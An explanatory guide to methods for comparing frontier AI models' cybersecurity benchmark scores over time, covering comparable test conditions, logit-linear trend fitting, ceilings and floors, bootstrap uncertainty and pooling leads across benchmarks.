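Evaluators add harder tasks as models improve, so an average over the whole set can't be compared with earlier averages. AISI now has 96 narrow tasks but uses only 70 of them for historical comparisons. But an old set contains many tasks that no longer distinguish between strong models. Of the 70 tasks, 43 belong to the two easiest levels and only 8 to the expert level, so a model that improved only on expert tasks could raise its overall score by at most 11 percentage points.

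To check whether the smaller set of tasks had affected its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. Each open-weight model still matched the same older closed models, which supports the estimate. However, the choice of tasks affects a comparison between neighbouring models less than it affects the slope of a line over several years.

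Sometimes the tasks stay roughly the same but the software around them changes. OpenAI ran its capture-the-flag tasks in an "original" set-up for o3 and earlier models and in a "refactored" one for GPT-5 and later models. Epoch AI treats the two sets of results as separate benchmarks. This rules out a direct comparison between o3 and GPT-5, but that comparison was unreliable anyway because no model appears in both sets. If OpenAI had rerun even one older model in the refactored set-up, analysts would have some idea of how much the change affected scores.

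Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show how much a scaffold can change a score. The model's system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model, includes a task outside cybersecurity in which the model must make a program run faster. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 sped the program up 190-fold and Mythos Preview 399-fold. But Opus 4.6 had reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. An analyst who compared that result with Mythos Preview's standard one would conclude that the newer model was slightly worse, even though its speed-up was about twice as large when both models used the standard scaffold.

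Anthropic also found a bug in its test software that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context, even if they could handle a million. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6 so that the bug would not lower the older model's scores.

A limit on working text matters most in long attempts. Many scaffolds handle it with compaction, which replaces the early part of a transcript with a summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compaction starts when the working text exceeds 130,000 tokens. Two evaluators who both allow 50 million tokens may still be running different tests if only one uses compaction, or if only one tells the model whether its submitted answer was correct.

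### Model versions, refusals and safeguards

One name can cover several models, as with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10. This is weak evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint is more capable, because if the two were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it.

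Epoch AI therefore lists the "early" and "April" versions of Mythos Preview as separate models. Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners the April version, while Microsoft's defensive benchmark has a result only for the early one. Combining the two in a single table row would produce an average that describes neither version. pointestimate's analysis relied on AISI's results for the early version.

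Published figures can also change without any announced change to the model. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, the figure in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but later reported 3 of 10. Two analysts who copied the figure before and after the change would have different scores, though neither had made a mistake.

Developers sometimes offer a special version of a model for security work. In May 2026, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). An updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), compared with 81.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5. The difference may come from fewer refusals or further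 training. It's impossible to tell which from the scores, so the two versions need separate rows.

Evaluators also differ in how they treat refusals. Counting a refusal as a failure measures what an ordinary user would get from the model, whereas retrying the task comes closer to measuring ability. AISI retried when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task. Leaving refused tasks out of the average inflates the score if the model mostly refuses the hard ones. Evaluators can find refusals only by reading transcripts, and AISI has examined 6,390 transcripts for refusals and faulty tools.

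Results with a developer's external safeguards turned off, such as AISI's on Zero Energy, need a separate series from results with them on. Mixing the two could make a new model look far ahead merely because it was the first tested without safeguards.

### Announcement, limited access or general release

Moving a model's release date changes its lead by the same amount. A model that is two months ahead of trend when announced is on trend if it is dated by a general release two months later. The choice of date matters a good deal for Mythos Preview, which pointestimate had to date by its system card, because some estimates of the model's lead are four weeks or less. Four weeks after the announcement, it was still not on general sale.

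A model's results can be announced months before its general release, as happened with OpenAI's o3. If an analyst dates o3 by its general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, the interval between them will be too short and progress will look faster than it was.

The best date depends on the purpose of the chart. The date of the first announced result is closest to when the ability first existed, although the developer may have had the model for some time by then. The general release date better indicates when the public, including attackers, could use it. For defenders, the start of limited access can matter most, because partners can begin repairing software that day. An analyst has to use the same kind of date for every model. If one model lacks that date, the analyst should report the lead under two dates.

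### Which earlier models to compare against

Analysts have good reason to fit the line only to record-setting models, because a line through all earlier models, including small and cheap ones, usually runs lower, so almost any leading model looks ahead of it. But this leaves few points. To test how much its result depended on any one of them, AISI left out each model in turn. Its estimate of the doubling time before Mythos Preview, 4.7 months, stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

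The start date of the series can matter more. In Lyptus Research's data, time horizons doubled every 9.8 months if the trend line starts in 2019 but every 5.7 months if it starts in 2024, according to a passage quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026). A new model will appear further ahead of the trend if the line starts in 2019, because that trend is slower.

An analyst also has to decide whether to include every developer or only one. Anthropic tracked the general ability of its models with its own version of a capability index, which gives each model one number estimated jointly from many benchmarks. Compared only with earlier Anthropic models, Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead. pointestimate estimated the model's place on Epoch AI's public index, which includes other developers, and found a lead of about one month, with a range of one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing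 one questionable benchmark and adding a few others raised the estimate to two months.

The two indices use different benchmarks, which might explain part of the gap. To check, pointestimate also converted Anthropic's own score to Epoch AI's scale, using the models that appear on both, and still got a lead of only 1.6 months. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the models in the baseline.

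When a developer has been behind its competitors in some area, catching up looks like a leap on a chart of only its own models. For example, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, far above earlier Anthropic models but only slightly above the 95% that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored in March.

The Anthropic-only comparison is still useful because Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, and its own history is the natural baseline for that. Anthropic regards the measure mainly as a way to rule out such a speed-up, since AI can't have accelerated progress if progress hasn't accelerated at all. The size of an acceleration is much harder to establish. Anthropic divided the slope of its trend after an earlier model by the slope before it, and the result ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the model chosen, according to *Overview*,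 a set of third-party notes on the system card. Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation because most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal, as the companion notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain.

To support a claim that AI progress in general has sped up, the baseline has to include models from all the leading developers. Otherwise, an apparent speedup may only reflect one company catching up with the others.

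### A checklist for the data table

Each score needs its own row, with enough detail for another analyst to decide whether to include it in the trend. If a detail is unknown, a blank cell is better than a guess, because the next analyst can then see what to ask the evaluator.

| Column | What to enter | If a row doesn't match the others |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark version and exact set of tasks | Use the tasks in common, or start a new series |
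| Budget | Tokens per attempt, what the count includes, and the price on the test date | Cut longer runs to the shared limit, or drop the row |
| Scaffold | Tools, compaction, hints and feedback | Rerun at least one older model on the new software |
| Metric | pass@1 or pass@k, and the number of attempts | Recalculate from the individual attempts |
| Model | Exact version or checkpoint, and its reasoning setting | Give each version its own row |
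| Safeguards | On or off, and how the evaluator treated refusals | Keep two separate series |
| Dates | Announcement, limited access and general release | Use one kind throughout, or report the lead under both |
| Baseline | Developer, and whether the model held the record at release | Fix the rule for inclusion before adding the new model |
| Source | Where the figure appeared and when, and whether someone read it off a chart | Choose one rule for conflicts; Epoch AI takes the most recent of OpenAI's published scores |

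## Fitting a logit-linear trend and reading off months ahead

Once every row in the table comes from a comparable test, the analyst can draw a line through the record scores. A straight line in percentages is the simplest, but it gives impossible scores at both ends of the scale. The line through Cybench's records soon passes 100% and, when traced backwards, drops below zero in autumn 2023. A straight line also implies that every percentage point is equal progress, yet a nine-point gain eliminates less than a fifth of a model's failures if it starts at 50% and nine tenths of them if it starts at 90%.

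Scores often follow an S-curve. They rise slowly while almost every task is too hard, quickly through the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. Analysts therefore convert each score to a scale on which this curve becomes a straight line.

### The logit and the months-ahead formula

The conversion starts from the odds of success, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate. A model that solves 80% of the tasks fails 20%, so its odds are 4 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

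logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Score | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

On the logit scale, the step from 50% to 80% is as large as the step from 20% to 50%, and the step from 90% to 99% is larger than either. Some testers already publish odds, including the security company XBOW for its test of attacks on websites. Epoch AI had to convert XBOW's figures back to percentages.

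A logit-linear trend is a straight line on the logit scale:

logit(p) = a + b·t

Here t is the release date in months from some starting point, a is the logit at month 0, and b is the rise per month. With more than two scores, the usual way to choose a and b is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the scores and the line. In percentages, the line becomes the S-curve p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·t)), which stays between 0% and 100%.

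A new model's lead is the time between its release and the date at which the line reaches its score:

months ahead = (logit(p_new) − a − b·t_new) / b

The numerator is the new model's height above the line on its release date. Dividing by b gives the time the line takes to climb that far. A negative result means the model is behind the trend.

### A made-up example

Suppose the record on some benchmark was 20% at month 0 and 50% at month 6. The logit rose from −1.386 to 0, so b is 1.386/6, or 0.231 a month. The odds rose from 1:4 to 1:1, doubling every three months. The line predicts odds of 4:1 at month 12, which is a score of 80%.

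A new model comes out in month 12 and scores 90%, which is a logit of 2.197. The logit trend predicts 80% for that month, a logit of 1.386, and rises 0.231 a month, so the model is (2.197 − 1.386)/0.231, or 3.5 months, ahead. A straight line in percentages also predicts 80% at month 12, but it rises 5 points a month, so it puts the same model only 2 months ahead.

The two answers differ only because the scores are near the top of the scale. Between 20% and 80%, the S-curve and the straight line are always within 2 percentage points of each other, so either works in that range. Cybench's record scores have passed 80%. The hypothetical model with 92% in December 2025 would be two months ahead of the straight line through the two record scores, but 4.5 months ahead of the logit line through the same scores.

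The logit scale also magnifies luck near the top. On a benchmark with 40 tasks and the slope from the made-up example, one more solved task adds the following to a model's lead:

| Tasks solved | Months added, logit line | Months added, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 21 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 30 to 31 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 36 to 37 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 38 to 39 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 39 to 40 | infinite | 0.5 |

A model that solves 39 tasks instead of 38 may simply have had a lucky run, yet it gains about three months. With one attempt at each of m tasks, chance in the new model's own score gives its lead a standard error of roughly

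1 / (b · √(m · p · (1 − p))) months

For a score of 90% on 40 tasks, the sampling error is equivalent to 2.3 months. At the same slope, it would be 0.4 months on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. A three-month lead near the top of a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence, but the same lead on a large one could be much stronger evidence.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers were fitting S-curves to benchmark scores before anyone plotted cyber benchmarks this way, but they usually plotted scores against the computing power used to train each model rather than its release date. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) credits Finnveden (2020) and Owen (2024) with extending such fits from a model's training error to its benchmark scores. Owen also combined models from different developers in one fit, even though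 some developers get more ability out of the same computing power than others.

Ruan and colleagues dealt with that difference by summarising each model's scores on several standard benchmarks, then fitting an S-curve from the summary to a harder test. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions. To estimate how much computing power a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model, they also subtracted the intercept of a fitted line and divided by its slope. The months-ahead calculation is the same, with time in place of computing power.

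A simple theory explains why the trend might be straight on the logit scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as

logit(score) = α · (C − D)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise steeply once models reach that level of difficulty.

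Suppose the best models' ability grows by a steady amount g each month. The logit of the record then rises by α·g a month, which is the slope b. A new model whose ability is x above the trend has a logit α·x above the line. Dividing by b cancels the α and gives the model's lead in months, x/g. Under this theory, the same model should have the same lead in months on every benchmark, although its lead in percentage points or logits will vary. In practice, the lead in months also varies between benchmarks, partly because of chance and partly because a single number can't describe everything a model is good at.

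Record scores do not always follow an S-curve. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-curve to the record scores on five general benchmarks, each with seven to ten records. Krakauer compared the fits by AIC, which rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra parameters, with lower values for better fits. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the ordinary S-curve fitted much better than the straight line, with an AIC of 16.7 against 29.6. On the mathematics test MATH, the straight line fitted better, with 36.0 against 43.5. On the other three benchmarks, the best and worst shapes differed by less than 2.5, which is weak evidence for any one shape.

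The comparison slightly disadvantages S-curves. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, so Krakauer's four-parameter S-curves get a penalty 4 points larger than a two-parameter straight line does. A logit-linear trend with a fixed floor and ceiling has only two parameters, so it would avoid the extra penalty. Still, a handful of record scores can rarely show which shape is right, so the best argument for the logit is that scores can't go above 100%.

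### Ceilings and floors

The formula assumes that a perfect solver would score 100%. If some tasks are faulty, the true ceiling is lower, and the raw percentage understates how well a model near that ceiling has done. Dividing every score by the ceiling before taking the logit corrects for this.

If one task in twenty in the made-up example is faulty, the highest achievable score is 95%. Dividing by that ceiling turns the old records of 20% and 50% into 21.1% and 52.6%, and the new model's 90% into 94.7%. The slope barely changes, from 0.231 to 0.238 a month, but the new model's lead grows from 3.5 months to 5.7.

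Epoch AI set the highest achievable score below 100% for two benchmarks. It used 95% for CyberGym because it found that about 5% of the weaknesses had descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, though it suspects the true ceiling is lower. It used 65% for ExploitGym, or about 584 of the 898 tasks, because the benchmark's developers estimated that only 60–70% of the weaknesses allow an attacker to run code.

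The lower ceiling is the less worrying one. Epoch AI reports that any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more would have made little difference to its results. This is because the two best models in the original ExploitGym results scored 17.5% and 13.4%, far below any plausible ceiling. The gap between them on the logit scale is 0.32 without a correction, 0.35 with a ceiling of 65% and 0.39 with a ceiling of 50%.

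CyberGym's top scores are much closer to the limit. pointestimate compared two models that scored 83.1% and 81.8%, a gap of 0.09 on the logit scale. With a ceiling of 95% the gap is 0.12, and with a ceiling of 88% it is 0.25, nearly three times the uncorrected figure. An analyst can't rule out an 88% ceiling from the scores alone, since the highest CyberGym score mentioned so far is 85.6%.

Estimating the ceiling from the data rarely works with so few scores. Krakauer's fits gave ceilings of 94% and 92% for two benchmarks, but an impossible 104% for the programming test HumanEval. Ruan and colleagues allowed the ceiling to vary only between 80% and 100%, and in most of their experiments the fitted ceiling was 100%. Inspecting the tasks for faults, as Epoch AI did with CyberGym, gives firmer evidence of the ceiling.

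Models can exceed a ceiling even when it comes from inspecting the problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 of them and found serious faults in 82 (59.4%), which suggests a ceiling of about 83.6%. But Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, perhaps because it remembered the published solutions. A score above the ceiling has no logit after rescaling. Without rescaling, pointestimate found a lead of ten months, far more than on any other benchmark it examined. Record scores had hardly risen for almost a year, so the slope b was small, and dividing by a small b makes any lead look long.

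Benchmarks can also have a floor. A model that guesses on questions with four options will get about 25% right. For a test of machine-learning tasks with both a floor and a ceiling, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) rescales scores as

p′ = (p − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

and counts anything below the floor as 0. Guessing is no help in finding a hidden flag, so most cyber benchmarks have a floor of zero, but partial credit can create a floor of another kind. On ExploitBench, almost every model earns the 12.5% of the marks for the two easiest steps, so a score of 20% there is only a little above the practical minimum.

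### Scores of exactly 0% or 100%

The logit of 0% is minus infinity and the logit of 100% is plus infinity, so neither score can go into the formula unadjusted. Both occur in the scores that Epoch AI collected. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark have 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test from Irregular in which a model must complete whole attacks, and Mythos Preview has 100% on SCONE-bench.

One common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to every result. A model that solves all 40 tasks then has 40.5 successes and 0.5 failures, which gives a logit of 4.39. The choice of a half is fairly arbitrary. Adding a whole success and a whole failure instead gives 3.71, and at the slope in the made-up example, that difference equals almost three months on the trend.

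Analysts can also fit the S-curve to the percentages themselves, without taking logits. Ho and colleagues do this by minimising the squared errors in the scores. A score of 0% then produces a small error if the curve is at 2% and a large one if it is at 30%. This method also gives less influence to scores near 0% and 100%, where a single task can change the logit a lot.

Dropping the zeros is simpler but can bias the trend. If several early models had about a 5% chance of success and only the lucky ones scored above zero, the remaining scores make early models look stronger than they were. The fitted line is then too shallow, which makes a new model seem further ahead than it is.

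None of these methods can give a precise lead for a new model that scores 100%, because the benchmark can't measure ability beyond a perfect score. The analyst can still calculate a minimum. A model that solves 40 of 40 tasks probably has a true success rate of at least 93% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). If that model came out at month 12 in the made-up example, it would be at least five months ahead.

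When all the older scores are zero, there is no trend to compare a new model with. pointestimate had this problem with The Last Ones, where no model before Mythos Preview had completed the whole range. The zeros also don't prove that the older models couldn't complete it, since a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time.

### How pointestimate fitted its lines

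In May 2026, pointestimate applied this method to each cyber benchmark that had enough earlier scores. The analysis fitted a logit-linear trend to the record scores from before Mythos Preview, leaving out that model as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out shortly afterwards. It then calculated how far ahead of the trend each new model was.

Epoch AI judges newer models in a similar way. When Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's general capability index, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compared that score with the trend for reasoning models before Astra. Ending the baseline at a fixed point matters most when several strong models appear close together, because each would otherwise raise the trend used to judge the next.

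pointestimate used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in each line. A bootstrap usually draws a random sample from the records, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and fits a new line to the sample. Repeating this many times produces a set of lines, each with its own lead. A 50% band contains the middle half of the lines on each date, and a 90% band leaves out the highest and lowest 5%. The post shades both bands on its charts, then pools the leads from all the benchmarks into one estimate.

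Another made-up example shows why the lines differ. Suppose a benchmark has six record scores:

| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 22% | 24% | 41% | 53% | 56% | 74% |

Least squares gives a slope of 0.232 and a prediction of 80% for month 12, almost the same as in the first example. A new model that scores 90% in month 12 is again 3.5 months ahead. Without the 74% record, the line is shallower and the lead grows to 4.5 months. Without the 22% record, the line is steeper and the lead shrinks to 2.9 months. Bootstrap samples leave out records like these at random, so their leads spread over a similar or wider range.

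### Uncertainty about the line and scatter around it

A bootstrap band shows where the trend line could plausibly lie, but not how far a typical new model lands from it. Even if analysts knew the true trend exactly, models would still fall above and below it, because developers release at irregular intervals, some put more effort into security skills than others, and every score includes some luck. To tell whether a new model is unusual, an analyst has to compare its distance from the line with those of ordinary earlier models.

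Standard regression formulas separate the two. If s is the typical distance between the records and the line, n is the number of records, t̄ is their average release date, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that date, the standard errors are

for the line: s · √(1/n + (t_new − t̄)²/S)

for a new model: s · √(1 + 1/n + (t_new − t̄)²/S)

The extra 1 in the second formula accounts for the scatter of individual models. Both standard errors grow as the new model's release date gets further from those of the older models, so a prediction for a year after the last record is much less certain than one for the following month.

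For the six made-up records, s is 0.196 on the logit scale, or 0.85 months of progress. At month 12, the 90% range is about 1.7 months on either side for the line and 2.5 months for a new model. A model that scores 87% is 2.2 months ahead, which is outside the range for the line but within the range for a new model, so a gap of that size would be fairly ordinary. The model that scores 90% is 3.5 months ahead, which is outside both ranges and therefore unusual.

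More data would narrow the range for the line much more than the range for a new model. With sixty records spread the same way over the same ten months, the range for the line would shrink to about 0.4 months on either side, while the range for a new model would still be 1.5. If a chart showed only the range for the line, many ordinary models would look like breaks in the trend.

pointestimate's bands are of the narrow kind, and the post notes that they don't include every source of uncertainty. The omission does little harm to its main conclusion, because wider bands would make it even harder to rule out that Mythos Preview was on trend. It would matter more to an analyst who reported a large lead. Such an analyst should also allow for the noise in the new model's own score. If older models mostly scored near 50% and the new one scores 95%, its logit is noisier than theirs, and even the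 wider range may be too narrow.

### Does progress keep a steady pace?

A logit-linear trend assumes the slope b stays the same over the whole period. If progress speeds up, a single line will be too shallow at the end, and new models will tend to appear ahead of the trend. Suppose the logit of the record rises by 0.15 a month for a year and by 0.30 a month after that, with a new record every three months. A line fitted to the records from month 0 to month 18 has a slope of 0.19. A model released in month 21 that exactly matches the faster pace comes out 3.3 months ahead of this line, even though it only continues a pace that began nine months earlier.

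There is good evidence that the pace has changed. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time for cyber tasks was 8 months. It later lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Cybench shows a similar pattern. The logit line through its record scores gives 42% for the end of 2024, which is only slightly closer to the low scores of that time than the straight line's 46%. Much of the poor fit must therefore come from something other than the shape of the scale, such as slow progress in 2024 and faster progress in 2025.

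Epoch AI tested the assumption on four measures of general, mathematical and programming ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and checked how well each predicted models released over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, a single straight line predicted less well than two lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for older models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

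Testing curves on later models is a better guide than checking how closely they fit existing data, because a flexible curve can fit random noise. But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact rate of progress. None of the four measures was specific to cybersecurity.

It's also easy to mistake steady progress for an acceleration. Ho and colleagues built an automatic test for a change of pace and ran it on artificial data in which ability grew at a constant rate. The test falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. In real data it found a change in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling needed to count as a detection.

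An analyst can start the baseline after a suspected change of pace, but this leaves fewer records and adds a choice that affects the result. A reasonable compromise is to report the lead against both the whole series and the recent part. If a model is four months ahead of the long-run trend but level with the recent one, this suggests that progress sped up some time before that model, rather than with it.

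### Record scores are not independent

Least squares and the ordinary bootstrap both treat the records as independent, but they aren't, because each record has to be higher than the one before. Krakauer adds that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so models aren't random draws from a population, as people taking a psychological test roughly are. Two successive models from one developer may share training data, methods and weaknesses, so finding both above the line is less informative than finding two models from unrelated developers there. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than a bootstrap of individual models suggests.

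Choosing the highest score also favours lucky results. Suppose five equally good models have an 80% chance of solving each task on a 40-task benchmark. The record will be their best score, which will average about 87%. A line fitted to such records is too high, so a new model with exactly the expected ability will tend to score below it. But analysts often pick out a new model because its scores are striking, so luck tends to inflate the new score too. These biases work in opposite directions but don't necessarily cancel out.

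An analyst can check how much the choice of records matters by repeating the fit on other selections of models. Epoch AI did so with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. It also tried a series with one value for each day, so that a period with many releases wouldn't look like a period of fast progress. Its broad conclusions stayed the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-curve to the upper boundary of all models' scores. This method uses more models than a list of records and should depend less on any one lucky result, but it needs many models tested in the same way, and few cyber benchmarks have that.

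### What a handful of points can show

With only a few records, very different curves can fit equally well and then diverge soon after the last one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time-horizon measure, fitted a two-parameter curve to data from 12 frontier models, because more flexible curves would probably have fitted the noise. It also noted that the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as steady exponential growth, so the data couldn't show whether or when progress would level off.

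*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) nevertheless fitted S-curves to METR's data and projected a plateau in the near future. The S-curve had by far the smallest error of the three kinds of curve it compared, but only on the models used to fit the curves. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was still above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's general index, so there was no plateau yet, at least on that measure.

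Very small samples also make the bootstrap less reliable. With four records, about one resample in 64 consists of the same record four times and can't determine a slope. With three, it is one in nine. Many of the other resamples contain only two different records, and a line through two points fits them perfectly however noisy they are. The resulting bands can be far too wide or too narrow.

Most cyber benchmarks are in this position. On AISI's capture-the-flag suites, pointestimate had only a handful of earlier records. Its best estimate was a lead of about two months, but the records were also consistent with no lead or a lead of several months.

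## Combining several benchmarks into one estimate

When the records on one benchmark are consistent with anything from no lead to a lead of several months, an analyst can estimate the lead on other benchmarks and combine the results. Averaging also keeps the analyst from judging a model only by its best skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports nearly equal ExploitBench scores for GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1%). But on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 48.4%. This second gap is more than five standard errors wide, so it isn't due to chance, and using either benchmark alone to predict the gap on the other would give a badly wrong estimate.

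There are two main ways to combine benchmarks. The first is to measure the new model's lead on each benchmark and then combine the leads. The second is to put all the scores on a single scale and then draw one trend line through them.

### Pooling the months

pointestimate used the first method. Each bootstrap draw produces a refitted line for every benchmark, and so one lead per benchmark. The analyst takes the median of those leads, which gives one number for the draw, and repeats this for many draws. Here are three made-up draws for five benchmarks, with leads in months:

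| Draw | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The central estimate is the median of the medians, which is 1.2 months here. With thousands of draws, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the medians give a range. Benchmark E has a nearly flat trend line, so its leads are long and unstable. They pull the mean up, but the median would be the same even if the 9 in the last row were a 90.

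Because the median resists outliers, it can also hide real progress. A model with leads of 0, 0, 0, 8 and 8 months has a median lead of zero, although it may have made a large advance in one kind of skill. The median also counts every benchmark equally, however good it is. pointestimate considers CyberGym the strongest piece of evidence against a large jump, but in the pool it counts no more than an AISI difficulty tier with a handful of records. A formal meta-analysis would weight each lead by its precision. If one benchmark gives a lead of 0 months with a standard error of 0.5, and another gives 3 months with a standard error of 2, the plain average is 1.5 months, while the precision-weighted average is about 0.2 months.

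Errors that affect several benchmarks at once are a more serious problem, because they make the range too narrow. Moving the model's release date by a month shifts every lead and the median by a month, but doesn't change the spread of the draws. A weak checkpoint or an unusually good scaffold can also affect all the results from one evaluator. Suppose each of five leads has an error of about 2 months. If the errors are independent, the median has an error of about 1.1 months. If half of the variance is common to all five, the error is 1.6 months, and adding more benchmarks cannot bring it below 1.4 months.

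The pool also leaves out any benchmark with too few older scores for a trend line. For GPT-5.5, pointestimate pooled only the benchmarks that had a result for that model, so the leads of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview may come from different sets of tests. The post describes the pooling as "more like a sanity check" than a formal meta-analysis, which is fair. The pooling can show that a large lead on one benchmark is unusual, but its range is too narrow to settle a difference of a month or two.

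### One scale for many benchmarks

A capability index can use benchmarks that have no trend line of their own. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits the formula from Ho and colleagues, logit(score) = α · (C − D), to many benchmarks together. Each model has a single ability C across all benchmarks, and each benchmark has its own difficulty D and slope α. The formula predicts a score of 50% when a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fitting procedure finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

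The method can work when most scores are missing, because some models have taken several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. If a model scores 80% on one benchmark and 50% on another, the second is harder for it. A model that has taken only the second can then be compared with models that have taken only the first. Two groups of benchmarks with no model in common can't be placed on one scale, so Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

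The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. Choosing another benchmark made very little difference to the results. The choice also has almost no effect on a lead measured in months, because stretching the scale stretches the trend line's slope by the same factor.

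### Three models and two benchmarks

A small made-up case shows the calculation. Models A and B took both benchmarks, and the newest model, C, took only the hard one.

| Model | Release | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | 50% | 5.9% |
| B | Month 6 | 80% | 50% |
| C | Month 8 | no score | 80% |

We fix the scale by giving the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's ability is then the logit of its score on the easy benchmark, which is 0 for A and 1.39 for B. B scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals B's ability, 1.39. From A to B, ability rises by 1.39 while the logit of the hard-benchmark score rises by 2.77 (from −2.77 to 0), so the hard benchmark's slope is 2.

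C scored 80% on the hard benchmark, which is a logit of 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 2 puts C 0.69 above the benchmark's difficulty, at an ability of 2.08. The formula predicts that C would score 89% on the easy benchmark, which it has not been run on.

The line through A and B rises 0.231 a month and reaches C's score of 2.08 at month 9. C came out in month 8, so it is one month ahead of trend.

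Suppose A had never taken the hard benchmark. B alone would determine the benchmark's difficulty but not its slope. An analyst who assumed a slope of 1 would put C at 2.77, which the line reaches at month 12, so C would appear to be four months ahead. At least two models of different ability have to take both tests to determine both difficulty and slope.

Even with enough overlap, the estimate depends a good deal on the weakest scores. If A had scored 10% on the hard benchmark instead of 5.9%, C's lead would be 1.8 months instead of one. On a difficult new benchmark, a few lucky successes or early refusals by an old model can therefore change the estimate for a new model. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet. This would tend to make the first model that does well on them look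 more capable than it is.

### The line through the index

The index formula contains no dates, so the analyst plots each record-setting model's ability against its release date and fits a line, without applying another logit because the formula already includes one. The analyst then reads off the lead as before.

Ho and colleagues found that the highest estimated ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they repeated the fit on 100 random selections of benchmarks, the slope ranged from 0.43 to 0.64. Across that range, a model 0.2 units above the trend line would be 3.8 to 5.6 months ahead, before allowing for error in the model's own ability estimate.

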